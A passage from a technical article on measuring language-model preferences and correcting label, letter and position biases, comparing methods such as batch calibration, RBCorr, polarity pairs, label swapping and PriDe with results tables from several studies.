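Researchers can also set the average to something other than an even split. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) uses prior matching, which reweights the labels until their average probabilities match a chosen distribution. The paper suggests equal probabilities when the researcher expects no class to be more common than another.

In the ten-question example, the average probability of Yes without the label pull would be about 69%. Prior matching with that target would recover b = 1.5 exactly. With a target of 50%, it would subtract about 2.68 and give five Yes answers, the same as BC. But setting the right target requires knowing the model's average approval, which is part of what the study is meant to measure.

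*OTTER* (2024), which adapts classifiers to new mixes of classes, estimates the new mix by combining labelled examples from one source with unlabelled examples from the new one. It warns that the estimate can be heavily biased on real data because it depends on assumptions about how the two sources differ. Preferences pose a more basic problem, since there is usually no earlier set of questions on which the model's true preferences are known.

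### Results on questions with known answers

BC usually helps in classification, where the zero-average assumption is often close to true. Zhou and colleagues report that it raised average accuracy over their 13 tasks by 8.2 points for PaLM 2-S and by 5.9 points for PaLM 2-L. It also avoided the failure that "N/A" caused for PaLM 2-S on the question-and-sentence task, and slightly raised accuracy there, to 82.5%.

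In the same experiments, BC also lowered accuracy on some tests. On two tests of whether a pair of sentences are paraphrases, PaLM 2-L fell from 73.2% to 70.4% and from 82.6% to 79.6%. On a small entailment test without solved examples, PaLM 2-S fell from 85.7% to 67.9%. Unequal class sizes would produce losses like these, though the accuracies alone don't establish the cause.

Zhang and colleagues state that their correction assumes the mix of correct labels is not extreme, and that it lowers accuracy when this assumption fails. On two tasks with 20 options each, the correction raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 75.2% and from 66.8% to 67.5%. On a separate collection of 46,320 decisions, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 68.0% to 65.0% and that of Qwen3-32B from 67.6% to 65.6%. These losses occurred even with the correction's strength reduced to 0.75, so reducing the strength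 does not by itself make the method safe.

Guo and Yuan's experiments show why balanced answers are poor evidence of a successful correction. In the 45 cases where a model gave nearly every item the same label, subtracting the batch average always restored balance between the labels, but it restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the remaining log-odds carried no information about the item. With new label pairs, BC restored balance in all 298 collapsed cases and accuracy in 207. Guo and Yuan could detect these failures because their items had correct answers. A preference study has none, so the researcher would see only that the model now answers Yes about half the time.

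Batch calibration (BC) does not guarantee balanced answers. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had models label excerpts from computer logs as anomalous or normal, with equal numbers of each. They counted a result as degenerate if a model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the excerpts anomalous. Of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, 11 were degenerate without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with BC.

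This can happen because values that average zero need not be evenly split between positive and negative. If nine questions have log-odds of 2 and one has −8, the average is 1, and subtracting it from each still leaves nine of the ten answers as Yes. Patel and colleagues' counts don't show whether this kind of skew caused the result in their data.

### A class-balanced calibration set

Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, makes the zero-average assumption more plausible by controlling which questions enter the average. The researcher draws a calibration set with equal numbers of questions for each correct answer, averages each label's log-probability over that set, and subtracts that average from the label's log-probability on every remaining question. The arithmetic is the same as in BC, but a surplus of questions whose correct answer is Yes can't shift the estimate.

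Bhatt and Ivanova tried calibration sets of 20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 questions, with 100 random draws at each size. Accuracy improved only slightly as the sets grew, and they settled on 100 questions. They tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families on about 6,600 Yes/No questions, 12,000 entailment questions with three labels and 12,000 exam questions with four options. To measure bias, they added up the absolute differences between each label's share of the answers and an equal share, then halved the total, so zero means the answers were evenly split among the labels.

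They compared RBCorr with CC and BC on the two smaller Llama 3.1 models. The table gives the uncorrected accuracy in percent and the change under each method in percentage points.

| Questions | Base 8B | CC | BC | RBCorr | Tuned 8B | CC | BC | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (Yes/No) | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 | 78.8 | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| Reading (Yes/No) | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 | 86.6 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
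| Properties of things (Yes/No) | 79.0 | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 | 86.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday knowledge (Yes/No) | 65.9 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 | 75.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Entailment, SNLI | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 | 53.4 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| Entailment, MultiNLI | 49.2 | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 | 59.7 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| Exams, humanities | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 57.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
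| Exams, social science | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 72.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Exams, science and technology | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 56.5 | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Exams, other subjects | 68.3 | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 71.5 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RBCorr lowered accuracy in five of the 20 comparisons and BC in four, never by more than 0.7 points. CC lowered it in nine, including all eight on exam questions. The large gains came from the base model on Yes/No and entailment questions, where it was most biased. On the reading questions, RBCorr reduced the base model's bias from 0.410 to 0.009. Where bias was already low, the correction sometimes increased it. On the social science exams, the base model's bias rose from 0.038 to 0.078.

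The comparison can't show how much a balanced calibration set helps, because all the test sets were already balanced. BC's assumption was therefore close to true, and the two methods gave similar results. A balanced calibration set should have an advantage when most of the correct answers are Yes.

Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction estimated in one setting works in another. They used calibration sets of 500 questions and changed the model, the prompt or the dataset, one at a time. They only switched between models in the same family and between datasets with the same type of question. A transfer counted as a success if it achieved at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction from a correction estimated in the target setting.

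| What changed | Transfers tested | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1,008 | 105 | 10.4% |
| Prompt | 624 | 65 | 10.4% |
| Dataset | 912 | 200 | 21.9% |

The criterion is strict where the target's own correction gains very little, since it is easy to fall short of 80% of a tiny gain. But the averages over all transfers are also discouraging. Transfers between models or prompts barely changed accuracy and slightly increased bias, while transfers between datasets raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

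These results suggest that preference studies should draw their calibration set from the preference questions themselves. A researcher could instead estimate the bias toward Yes from factual questions, half of which have the answer Yes, and subtract it from the results on questions about approval. But Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections mostly failed to transfer even between sets of factual questions, so this correction may not transfer to questions about approval, even with the same model and prompt format.

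### Balancing the set with polarity pairs

Class balance requires knowing which questions should get a Yes. The researcher can look this up for arithmetic, but the proper answer to a preference question is whatever the model prefers, which is what the researcher is trying to measure.

Substitutes for an answer key introduce errors of their own. Choosing equal numbers of questions that the model answered Yes and No relies on the biased answers to select the set. In the ten-question example, this would pair the only raw No, at −0.5, with one of the nine raw Yes answers. The average would be 0 with question 9, suggesting no pull, but 2 with question 1. Choosing issues on which people are evenly divided works only if the model's opinions are also evenly divided on them.

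Polarity pairs balance the batch by asking about each item in two opposite ways, such as "Do you approve of this policy?" and "Do you oppose this policy?". The researcher draws perhaps 50 items at random from the study and asks both questions about each. Whether the model approves or disapproves, it should answer Yes to one question and No to the other. The 100 questions should therefore get equal numbers of Yes and No answers, even if the researcher doesn't know the model's opinion on any item.

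The researcher averages the 100 log-odds to estimate b, then subtracts that estimate from the log-odds of every question in the study, including items that have only one wording. For a question in the reversed wording, the corrected log-odds is −d, so the researcher has to reverse its sign to put both wordings on the same scale. The calibration set must include both members of a pair or neither, because the preference in an unmatched question does not cancel out of the average. If a parsing error removes one member, the researcher should drop the other. With a running estimate, both members should go into the same group for the same reason.

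The estimate should average log-odds rather than probabilities. In the ten-question example, averaging the probability of Yes over both wordings gives about 71%, or 0.89 in log-odds, well below the true pull of 1.5.

Each pair also gives its own estimate of the pull, and comparing these estimates shows whether one constant is enough. If a model's log-odds of Yes are 2.3 for "approve" and 0.7 for "oppose", the pull on that item is half their sum, 1.5, and the preference is half their difference, 0.8. If the half-sums cluster around 1.5 for all 50 items, subtracting 1.5 throughout the study is reasonable. If they range from −1 to 4, a single constant will overcorrect some items and undercorrect others. In that case, it is better to ask every question in both wordings and take half the difference each time. This doubles the number of questions but allows the pull to vary from item to item.

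## Swapping labels and positions

A polarity pair separates the label pull b from the preference d by asking about one item in two opposite wordings. In an A/B choice, a researcher can separate them without rewording the question, by asking it twice and swapping the options' labels the second time. This label swap doubles the number of questions, but it needs no empty input and no assumption about the average preference in a batch. It does assume that the preference and the pull stay the same when the labels are swapped.

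### Two forms, two unknowns

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a model prefers outcome x to outcome y. The first form of the question lists x as Option A and y as Option B, and the second lists y as A and x as B. The reference label is A in both forms, and d is positive if the model prefers x. That preference raises the log-odds of A in the first form and lowers them in the second:

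L₁ = d + b

L₂ = −d + b

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the pull, and adding them cancels the preference:

d = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

b = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

If L₁ is 5.2 and L₂ is 3.8, then d = 0.7 and b = 4.5. The model chooses A with probability 99.5% in the first form and 97.8% in the second. The log-odds of A fall by 1.4 when A stands for y instead of x, and half of that fall, 0.7, is the preference for x. Without the pull toward A, this preference would give x a probability of 67%. A researcher who saw only the chosen letters would see A both times, a pattern known as position lock, and might wrongly conclude that the model is indifferent.

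The two equations have a solution whatever the measurements are, so solving them doesn't test whether the pull is the same in both forms. A model with no preference, but with a pull of 5.2 in the first form and 3.8 in the second, would produce the same two numbers. The estimate of d includes half of any difference in pull between the forms. This is a bigger risk when the pull is large, because a modest proportional change in it can then look like a preference. Repeating the pair in several paraphrases helps, because the preference is more credible if d stays near 0.7 while b varies.

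### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

A common way to combine the two forms is to average the probability of choosing x. In the example, x gets 99.5% in the first form and 2.2% in the second, for an average of 51%. Averaging the log-odds of x instead, which are 5.2 and −3.8, gives 0.7, or a probability of 67%.

The gap arises because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities saturates: it is steep near 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. Adding 0.1 to log-odds of 0 raises the probability by about 2.5 percentage points, but adding it to log-odds of 5.2 raises the probability by only about 0.05 points. The strong pull toward A puts both forms on the flat part of the curve, so a difference of 1.4 in log-odds becomes a difference of only 1.6 percentage points in probability. The average is above an even split by only half of that, or 0.8 points.

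The next table keeps the preference at 0.7 and changes only the pull.

| Label pull b | Probability of x when x is A | Probability of x when x is B | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 85% | 43% | 64% |
| 2 | 94% | 21% | 58% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% | 53% |
| 4.5 | 99.5% | 2% | 51% |

The average probability always falls on the correct side of 50%, so it is good enough for identifying which option a model prefers. But it is misleading about how strong the preference is, and therefore about differences between models. A model with a preference of 2 and a pull of 4.5 averages 54%, which makes its preference look weaker than that of a model with a preference of 0.7 and a pull of 1. Mazeika and colleagues used averages of this kind, pooled answer shares, as preference strengths.

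Averaging log-odds requires precise probabilities. If the software rounds 0.995 and 0.978 to 0.99 and 0.98, the estimated preference drops from 0.7 to 0.35. Researchers should therefore store the logits or log-probabilities.

### Separating the letter from the position

In both forms above, the option labelled A also comes first. The estimate of b therefore combines two pulls, one toward the letter A and one toward the first option. Call the letter pull a and the position pull p. To tell them apart, the researcher varies two things independently: which content carries the letter A, and whether the option labelled A or the one labelled B comes first. This makes four forms of the question, with these log-odds of A:

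| | Option A comes first | Option B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| x carries the letter A | d + a + p = 2.2 | d + a − p = 0.2 |
| y carries the letter A | −d + a + p = 0.8 | −d + a − p = −1.2 |

Each unknown has the same sign in two cells and the opposite sign in the other two, or the same sign in all four. Adding and subtracting the cells accordingly gives:

d = [(2.2 + 0.2) − (0.8 − 1.2)] / 4 = 0.7

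a = (2.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 − 1.2) / 4 = 0.5

p = [(2.2 + 0.8) − (0.2 − 1.2)] / 4 = 1.0

The column in which A comes first is the ordinary two-form swap. On its own it gives the correct preference, 0.7, and a combined pull of 1.5, so a researcher who needs only the preference can skip the other column.

For the swap to work, each outcome has to change both its letter and its position. Suppose the researcher exchanges only the letters, so x comes first both times. The log-odds of A are then 2.2 and −1.2, and half their difference is 1.7, which is the preference plus the position pull. If the researcher instead changes only the order, so each option keeps its letter, the log-odds of x are 2.2 and 0.2. They average 1.2, which is the preference plus the letter pull.

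The four cells also allow a consistency check, because there are four measurements and only three unknowns. Half the difference within each column should give the same preference, and here both columns give 0.7. If they disagreed, the model's preference would depend on the layout, perhaps because a list that starts with B is unusual.

### Evidence on letters and positions

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, investigated whether letters or positions cause more of the bias. They tested 20 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each letter, they computed the accuracy on questions whose correct answer had that letter, and they measured bias as the standard deviation of these accuracies. Llama 30B scored 68.2% on MMLU, a large exam benchmark, when they moved every correct answer to A, and 41.2% when they moved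 them all to D.

They then changed the letters in two ways. In one version they shuffled them, so that the list might run B, D, A, C and no letter belonged to a fixed place. In the other they removed the letters and had the model choose among the texts of the options. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with accuracies in percent, were:

| Version | Bias, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Bias, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
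|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual letters | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

The bias persisted when letters no longer matched positions and nearly disappeared when the letters were removed, which suggests that the letters were the main cause in this model. Using 1 to 4 instead of A to D lowered the bias on MMLU only to 3.8. Telling the model that the options were in random order raised the bias slightly, to 6.1.

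Other models didn't fit this picture as well. Llama 30B, Vicuna 33B and Falcon 40B kept a clear bias without letters. In Llama 2 13B the bias on MMLU rose from 7.5 to 9.6, as it would if a preference for certain letters had been partly cancelling an opposite preference for certain positions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the letter preference is the more important cause and that the position preference is irregular. Removing the letters also changes how the model answers, which weakens the comparison. For the open models, the researchers compared the length-adjusted probabilities of whole option texts, and this alone could change the bias. Removing the letters also lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points on average when the prompt had no solved examples, so it is a poor remedy.

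More recent results instead show a larger effect from order than from letters, although they come from a specially trained model. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards for choosing the same content when the options exchange places. They then changed only the letters, or only the order, and measured how consistently the trained model chose the same content. On JudgeBench, where the model decides which of two responses is better, consistency was 79.0% when only the letters changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. Order had the larger effect on six of the seven benchmarks. The exception was PreferenceBench, which also compares two responses, with 62.8% for letters and 66.9% for order. Changing both together, as in training, gave 87.2% on PreferenceBench, but on the other six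 benchmarks it gave lower consistency than changing only the letters. The untrained model may behave differently.

The cause differs between models and tasks, so a researcher who needs to know it should run the four forms on the model in question.

### PriDe: estimating the pull from a sample

Asking every question in every order is expensive when there are more than two options. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", which uses the extra orders on a small sample only. With four options it works like this:

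1. Draw a random sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Ask each sampled question in four cyclic orders. The letters stay in place and the contents rotate, so each content appears once at each letter.
3. For each sampled question, average the log-probability of each letter over the four orders. Exponentiate the four averages and renormalise them. The result is that question's prior.
4. Average the priors of all the sampled questions into one global prior.
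5. Ask each remaining question once, in its original order. Divide each letter's probability by the global prior and renormalise.

The third step works because the rotation pairs each letter with every content once. In any one order, a letter's log-probability is the sum of the letter's own pull, the model's support for the content at that letter, and a constant that is the same for all letters. Over the four orders, the support adds up to the same total for every letter, so only the pulls can make the averages differ. With two options, the third step is the same as taking half the sum of L₁ and L₂.

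PriDe relies on two assumptions. First, the prior for the letters must not depend on which content has which letter or on the order of the contents, and the support for each content must not depend on its letter. Second, the prior must be similar across questions, because the fifth step applies one average prior to questions that weren't used to estimate it. Zheng and colleagues don't try to separate the effect of letter from that of position, so the estimated prior includes both.

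With a 5% sample, PriDe needs 1.15 times as many model runs as asking each question once, compared with 4 times for full rotation, which asks every question in all four cyclic orders. But PriDe removes less bias. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it lowered the average bias of the 20 models by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3, while full rotation lowered bias by 8.6 and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe could also add bias where there was little to begin with, as with Llama 2 70B, whose bias on the same questions rose from 2.3 to 5.2.

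The estimates of the prior were stable across samples of 2% to 20% of the questions. They also transferred reasonably well between exam subjects, though they lost a little accuracy when the subjects were very different. Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections, by contrast, mostly failed to transfer between datasets, but the two studies used different criteria for success. Zheng and colleagues still recommend re-estimating the prior when the type of question changes.

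Two details of PriDe need changing for measuring preferences. PriDe gets its final answers by averaging probabilities over the different orders for the sampled questions, and by dividing by the prior for the others. With a pull of 4.5, the same preference of 0.7 would then be measured as 51% if its question was sampled and 67% if it wasn't. Averaging log-odds for the sampled questions avoids this. The fourth step also averages probabilities, which gives extreme pulls less weight, as in CC and BC, so averaging log-odds is better there too.

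*CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses swapped questions to learn an adjustment across the whole range of probabilities, instead of subtracting one constant. The adjustment makes a model's judgments agree when positions or letters change. It keeps the model's probabilities in the same order but can correct some parts of the range more than others.

### Flip rate and skew

A correction can even out how often a model picks each letter without making its answers any more stable. Park and Lee separated these two effects in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (October 2026), a study of 41 open-weight model versions and 12 benchmarks. They asked every question in all its cyclic orders and recorded which content the model chose each time. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen content was not the same in every order. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers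 to those questions are spread across the letters, as a standard deviation.

A common bias score is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. When each content appears equally often at each letter, this score splits exactly into two factors:

pooled bias = flip rate × skew

If the model chooses the same content every time, a question adds equally to each letter's count, because the rotation puts that content under each letter once. Only questions where the chosen content changes during the rotation can make the counts uneven.

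Suppose two models each choose A in 31% of their answers to four-option questions, and B, C and D in 23% each. Both have a pooled bias of 0.035. In the first model, 40% of the questions flip, and A gets 40% of the answers to them. In the second, only 10% flip, but A gets 85% of the answers to them. The pooled score doesn't show that the first model is far less stable.

The two factors also have different correlates, and possibly different causes. Across combinations of model and benchmark, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. Within a benchmark, flips were concentrated among questions where the model's top two options were close. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping one has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The skew depends more on the letter prior. Ok and colleagues found that dividing the answers by each model's own estimated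 prior reduced the skew by about 36%, while dividing by the same prior with its letters shuffled increased it by about 34%. The flip rate changed little in either case.

These correlates suggest that flips will be common in preference data. A slight preference shows up as a small gap between the leading options, and preference questions often have no clearly superior option.

With more than two options, a flip rate measured on only some of the possible orders is a lower bound, because a question whose answer is stable in those orders can change in another. Of the four-option questions that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 possible orders, 37.7% flipped within the four cyclic orders and 47.2% flipped within all 24.

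If a model doesn't give the same answer every time, researchers also need to repeat identical prompts, or they would attribute random variation to the order of the options. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models exam questions with the options in four orders, and repeated one of the orders. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer in 21.0% of comparisons between different orders, but also in 16.8% of comparisons between identical prompts. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the prompt did.

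### What each correction changes

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with two other corrections. The first, a variant of batch calibration (BC), divides each letter's probability by that letter's average probability in a sample. The second, the reversal product, presents each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option's content, and chooses the content with the largest product.

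The placement range measures bias. It is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when all the correct answers are moved to one letter, with each letter tried in turn. The table covers benchmarks with at least three options. It gives the skew relative to no correction, and the other changes in percentage points or as a percentage of all questions. A question is stably wrong if the model chooses the same wrong answer, whatever its letter, in every cyclic order of the options.

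| Correction | Placement range | Relative skew | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Change in accuracy | Change in stably wrong questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 0.68 | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| BC variant | 8.2 | 0.61 | 2.6% | 1.3% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 0.76 | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
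| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 0.63 | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, since nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped, although it improved the placement range about as much as the reversal product did. It changed which letters the unstable answers fell on. Before correction, 34.9% of the answers to flipping questions fell on the letter with the highest prior. After PriDe, 22.8% of the answers to those same questions did, close to the 25% expected from an even split across four options.

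The instability that remains after PriDe can change which of two models ranks as more accurate. Changing the order of the options reversed the ranking of 15.4% of model pairs, both without correction and after PriDe. After the reversal product, it reversed the ranking of 10.6%.

The reversal product made answers more stable, but often by settling them on a wrong option. About two in five of the questions that stopped flipping became stably wrong, and the share of stably wrong questions rose by more than accuracy did. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already favored the wrong option, choosing it most often across the different orders. A preference study has no answer key to show whether the option a model favors is wrong.

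In an A/B question, the reversal product is equivalent to the label swap. Multiplying the probabilities from the two orders adds their log-odds for x, which gives 2d, where d is their average. The combined answer can't flip when the order is swapped, because it weights both orders equally, and it favors one option even when d is 0.01. Its stability is therefore not evidence of a real preference. The size of d and the share of questions whose raw answers flipped are more informative.

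### Adding a known letter preference

Ok and colleagues also tested the corrections on a bias whose true size they knew. They took the stored scores from 535 MMLU questions and shifted each letter's score by a fixed amount in every order, using one of four patterns. The first raised A and B and lowered C and D, the second raised A and C and lowered B and D, the third raised A and D and lowered B and C, and the fourth raised only A. After each shift, they estimated the priors again and applied all the corrections.

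PriDe largely removed every pattern. The reversal product was unaffected by the first two patterns but left the outer-letter pattern almost intact. Reversing four options swaps the answers at A and D and those at B and C, so each answer receives the pulls of either A and D or B and C. If A has a pull of +1 and D has −1, they cancel. If A and D both have +1 and B and C both have −1, answers that appear at A and D gain 2 and those that appear at B and C lose 2, leaving a gap of 4. A pull toward A alone cancels only in part.

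Natural letter preferences have a part that cancels when the option order is reversed and a part that doesn't. In the four-option benchmarks, the part that remained had on average about half the standard deviation of the whole preference. A study with four options should therefore rotate the contents through all the letters instead of only reversing their order. With two options, swapping them is enough, because any preference for A or B favors each option once and so cancels completely.

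The researchers added a pull that was the same in every question, so the test shows that PriDe can remove a constant pull, but not that models' own pulls are constant.

### Why flips remain, and what to do about preferences

If the pull were constant and PriDe estimated it exactly, the corrected answers would be the same in every order, except for ties. They aren't, so at least one assumption fails. Ok and colleagues do not determine how much of the remaining instability comes from estimation errors, pulls that differ between questions, or other departures from the model.

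Differences between questions would be enough to produce the pattern. Suppose that four A/B questions have preferences of 0.4 in size and pulls toward A of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every pull exceeds the preference, so the model answers A in both forms of every question, and its chosen outcome flips when the labels are swapped. Subtracting the average pull of 2.5 leaves pulls of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, all still larger in size than 0.4. The model now answers A to two questions and B to the other two, so the letters are balanced, but all four choices still flip with the labels. Swapping the labels and comparing the two forms of each question separately recovers the right preference in all four, because half the difference between the forms is the preference of 0.4, whatever that question's pull is.

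A global correction can do much better when the bias is strong and fairly uniform. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues applied PriDe to Llama 3.1 8B, before training it themselves, on tasks where the model judged which of two responses was better. The share of pairs on which it chose the same response in both orders rose from 22.6% to 69.1% on PreferenceBench and from 25.2% to 46.2% on MT-Bench, but fell from 34.8% to 16.2% on JudgeBench. The small net change in the flip rate that Ok and colleagues report is thus an average, and the effect on a single model and task can be large in either direction.

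For preferences, it is safest to swap every question and take half the difference in log-odds. This doubles the number of runs in an A/B study, whereas PriDe with a 5% sample increases it by 5%. If a full swap takes too many runs, the spread of the sample's estimates of b shows how far a single-form answer can be off after correction, as it does with polarity pairs. In the four-question example, the pulls have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so a corrected log-odds of 0.4 from one form could easily have the wrong sign. A researcher can swap the questions whose corrected log-odds are within that margin of zero and accept the single form for the rest.

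The swap works for A and B because the letters have no meaning of their own, so each can stand for either outcome. Answers like "yes" and "very important" can't be reassigned this way, and replacing them with letters can still leave verdict attachment, a tendency to give the affirmative answer.

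## When only the chosen letter is visible

Subtracting a label pull, or taking half the difference between two forms of a question, requires the log-odds of the answer labels. Researchers can read these from any model they run on their own machines, but companies that host models often return only the text of the answer. Researchers can still swap the labels, ask each form of the question repeatedly, and count how often the model chooses each letter, but this takes more samples than most studies collect. With too few samples, a strong label pull can make a real preference look like indifference.

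### Which models return probabilities

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for GPT-4o, but only for the 20 most probable tokens. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, found that the answer labels were consistently among those 20. It reports that log-probabilities were not available for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), however, analyses the top 20 log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two studies may have accessed the model through different services, or through the same service at different times.

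All of these models now have successors, so neither list is a guide to late 2026. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) write in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, that commercial APIs rarely expose option probabilities. Access can differ between models from the same provider, so researchers should check the documentation for the exact model and reasoning setting they plan to use.

If a model reasons before it answers, its first token begins the reasoning, so a first-token prior means little even when the provider returns probabilities. *Do Stop Me Now* inserted an empty thinking section into the replies of open reasoning models and read the next token as the answer. In a preference study, this method would measure the label prior of a model that has skipped its reasoning, which may differ from the same model's prior in normal use.

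When a model reasons before answering, researchers have to sample whole answers, because the reasoning has usually settled the choice before the letter's probability can be read. Suppose that 70% of a model's reasoning runs favour A, and that the final letter matches the reasoning with probability 99.9%. The log-odds of A at the final letter are then 6.9 after runs that favour A and −6.9 after the others. Over many runs the model chooses A about 70% of the time, or 0.85 in log-odds, but no single run gives this figure. A prior estimated at the last token would also miss any label pull that had already influenced the reasoning.

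### When the first token and the written answer differ

Some models write an answer that differs from their most probable first label even without a separate reasoning phase. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that ranking labels by probability suited models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions poorly and wrote completions that were hard to interpret. Instruction-tuned models write readable answers but may begin with "Sure" or refuse to choose.

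Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two readings in six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 survey questions about public issues and shuffled the options ten times. The first-token reading was the option letter with the highest probability. For the written reading, they trained a classifier to match each full reply to an option. The readings disagreed on 66.2% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but a considerable part had other causes.

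Instructing the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement in five of the six. Showing them an example of the answer format was less successful. The example ended with "Answer: C", and the largest Llama 2 then gave C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the single-letter instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly. The example pulled the first token toward C much more than it did the full reply, so subtracting the first-token pull from the written answers would have introduced a bias.

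These models all date from 2023. A newer study, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), found much better agreement when models simulated people's answers to the World Values Survey. The first-token probabilities closely matched how often each answer appeared in repeated generation. The study limits this result to survey questions with fixed options. Researchers who do have probabilities can make the same comparison on a sample of their own questions before relying on the first token.

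### Balancing the prompt

When researchers have only a model's written answers, they can cancel label and position biases by asking each question in every combination of order and labels. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested this on a 2023 version of GPT-4. They showed the model three sets of items, such as five countries per set, and asked whether the second or third set was closer to the first. They filled the sets at random, so an unbiased model should have chosen each option about half the time overall.

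Each of 180 triplets had 32 prompts, one for every combination of five features: whether the labels were letters or symbols, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set, and whether it asked for an explanation. GPT-4 chose the first option in 63.2% of its 5,447 usable answers. The next table shows how this share varied with the prompt, as did the share choosing B over C when the labels were letters.

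| Prompts | First option chosen | B chosen over C |
|---|---|---|
| Letter labels | 53.6% | 74.3% |
| Symbol labels | 73.4% | – |
| "Closer" | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| "Farther" | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| No explanation | 67.9% | 78.8% |
| With explanation | 58.3% | 69.5% |

Replacing the letters with symbols nearly removed the label pull (GPT-4 chose "%" over "*" 54.2% of the time) but strengthened the pull toward the first option. Changing "closer" to "farther" weakened both pulls. Polarity pairs assume that the pull stays the same when the question is reversed, so this result is a reason for caution in using them. The most biased prompt used letters in the usual order and asked for the closer set. With that prompt, GPT-4 chose B, which was also the first option, 91.7% of the time.

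Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random had almost no effect. The same notice changed Llama 3.1's lean toward the first option into a stronger lean toward the second. The least biased prompt also differed between the two models, so a prompt that looks neutral in one model may not be neutral in another.

Brucks and Toubia then took the majority answer over all 32 prompts for each triplet. GPT-4 now chose the second set 50.01% of the time, and Llama 3.1 chose it 50.06%. This is weak evidence that the answers improved, because the design gives both sets the same advantages, and the researchers point out that a coin flip would also be unbiased. In a separate experiment with single words, they compared GPT-4's choices with a rough computed measure of similarity and found that aggregating also improved accuracy. For a preference study, a majority vote also has the drawback of treating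 17 votes to 15 the same as 32 to 0. If 32 versions are too many, Brucks and Toubia recommend balancing at least the order and the labels.

Didenko and colleagues call permuting the options the only viable remedy when an API returns only text, but they kept the options in a fixed order in their main run. They asked 20 models to choose between two courses of action in 224 scenarios, and scored each model by how often it chose the option expressing a particular value, such as autonomy. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but its surviving records omit the number of items, the models and the size of the effects. In 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify automatically, the option that raised the score came second. A model biased toward the second option would therefore score higher whatever its values.

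The models ranked similarly on the benchmark across topics, languages, temperatures and assigned roles. But the answer options always appeared in the same order, so a constant bias toward one option would persist across all these conditions and could contribute to the stable ranking. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and plan to repeat part of the study with the options in both orders.

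The study could have balanced the order without extra queries by asking half of its repeated questions in the other order, which would have measured the order effect directly. Most of the models answered every scenario 30 times at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. The repeats were almost identical, with a median consistency of about 99.5%, so the 6,338 to 11,200 answers per model carried only as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones.

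### How sampling loses a preference

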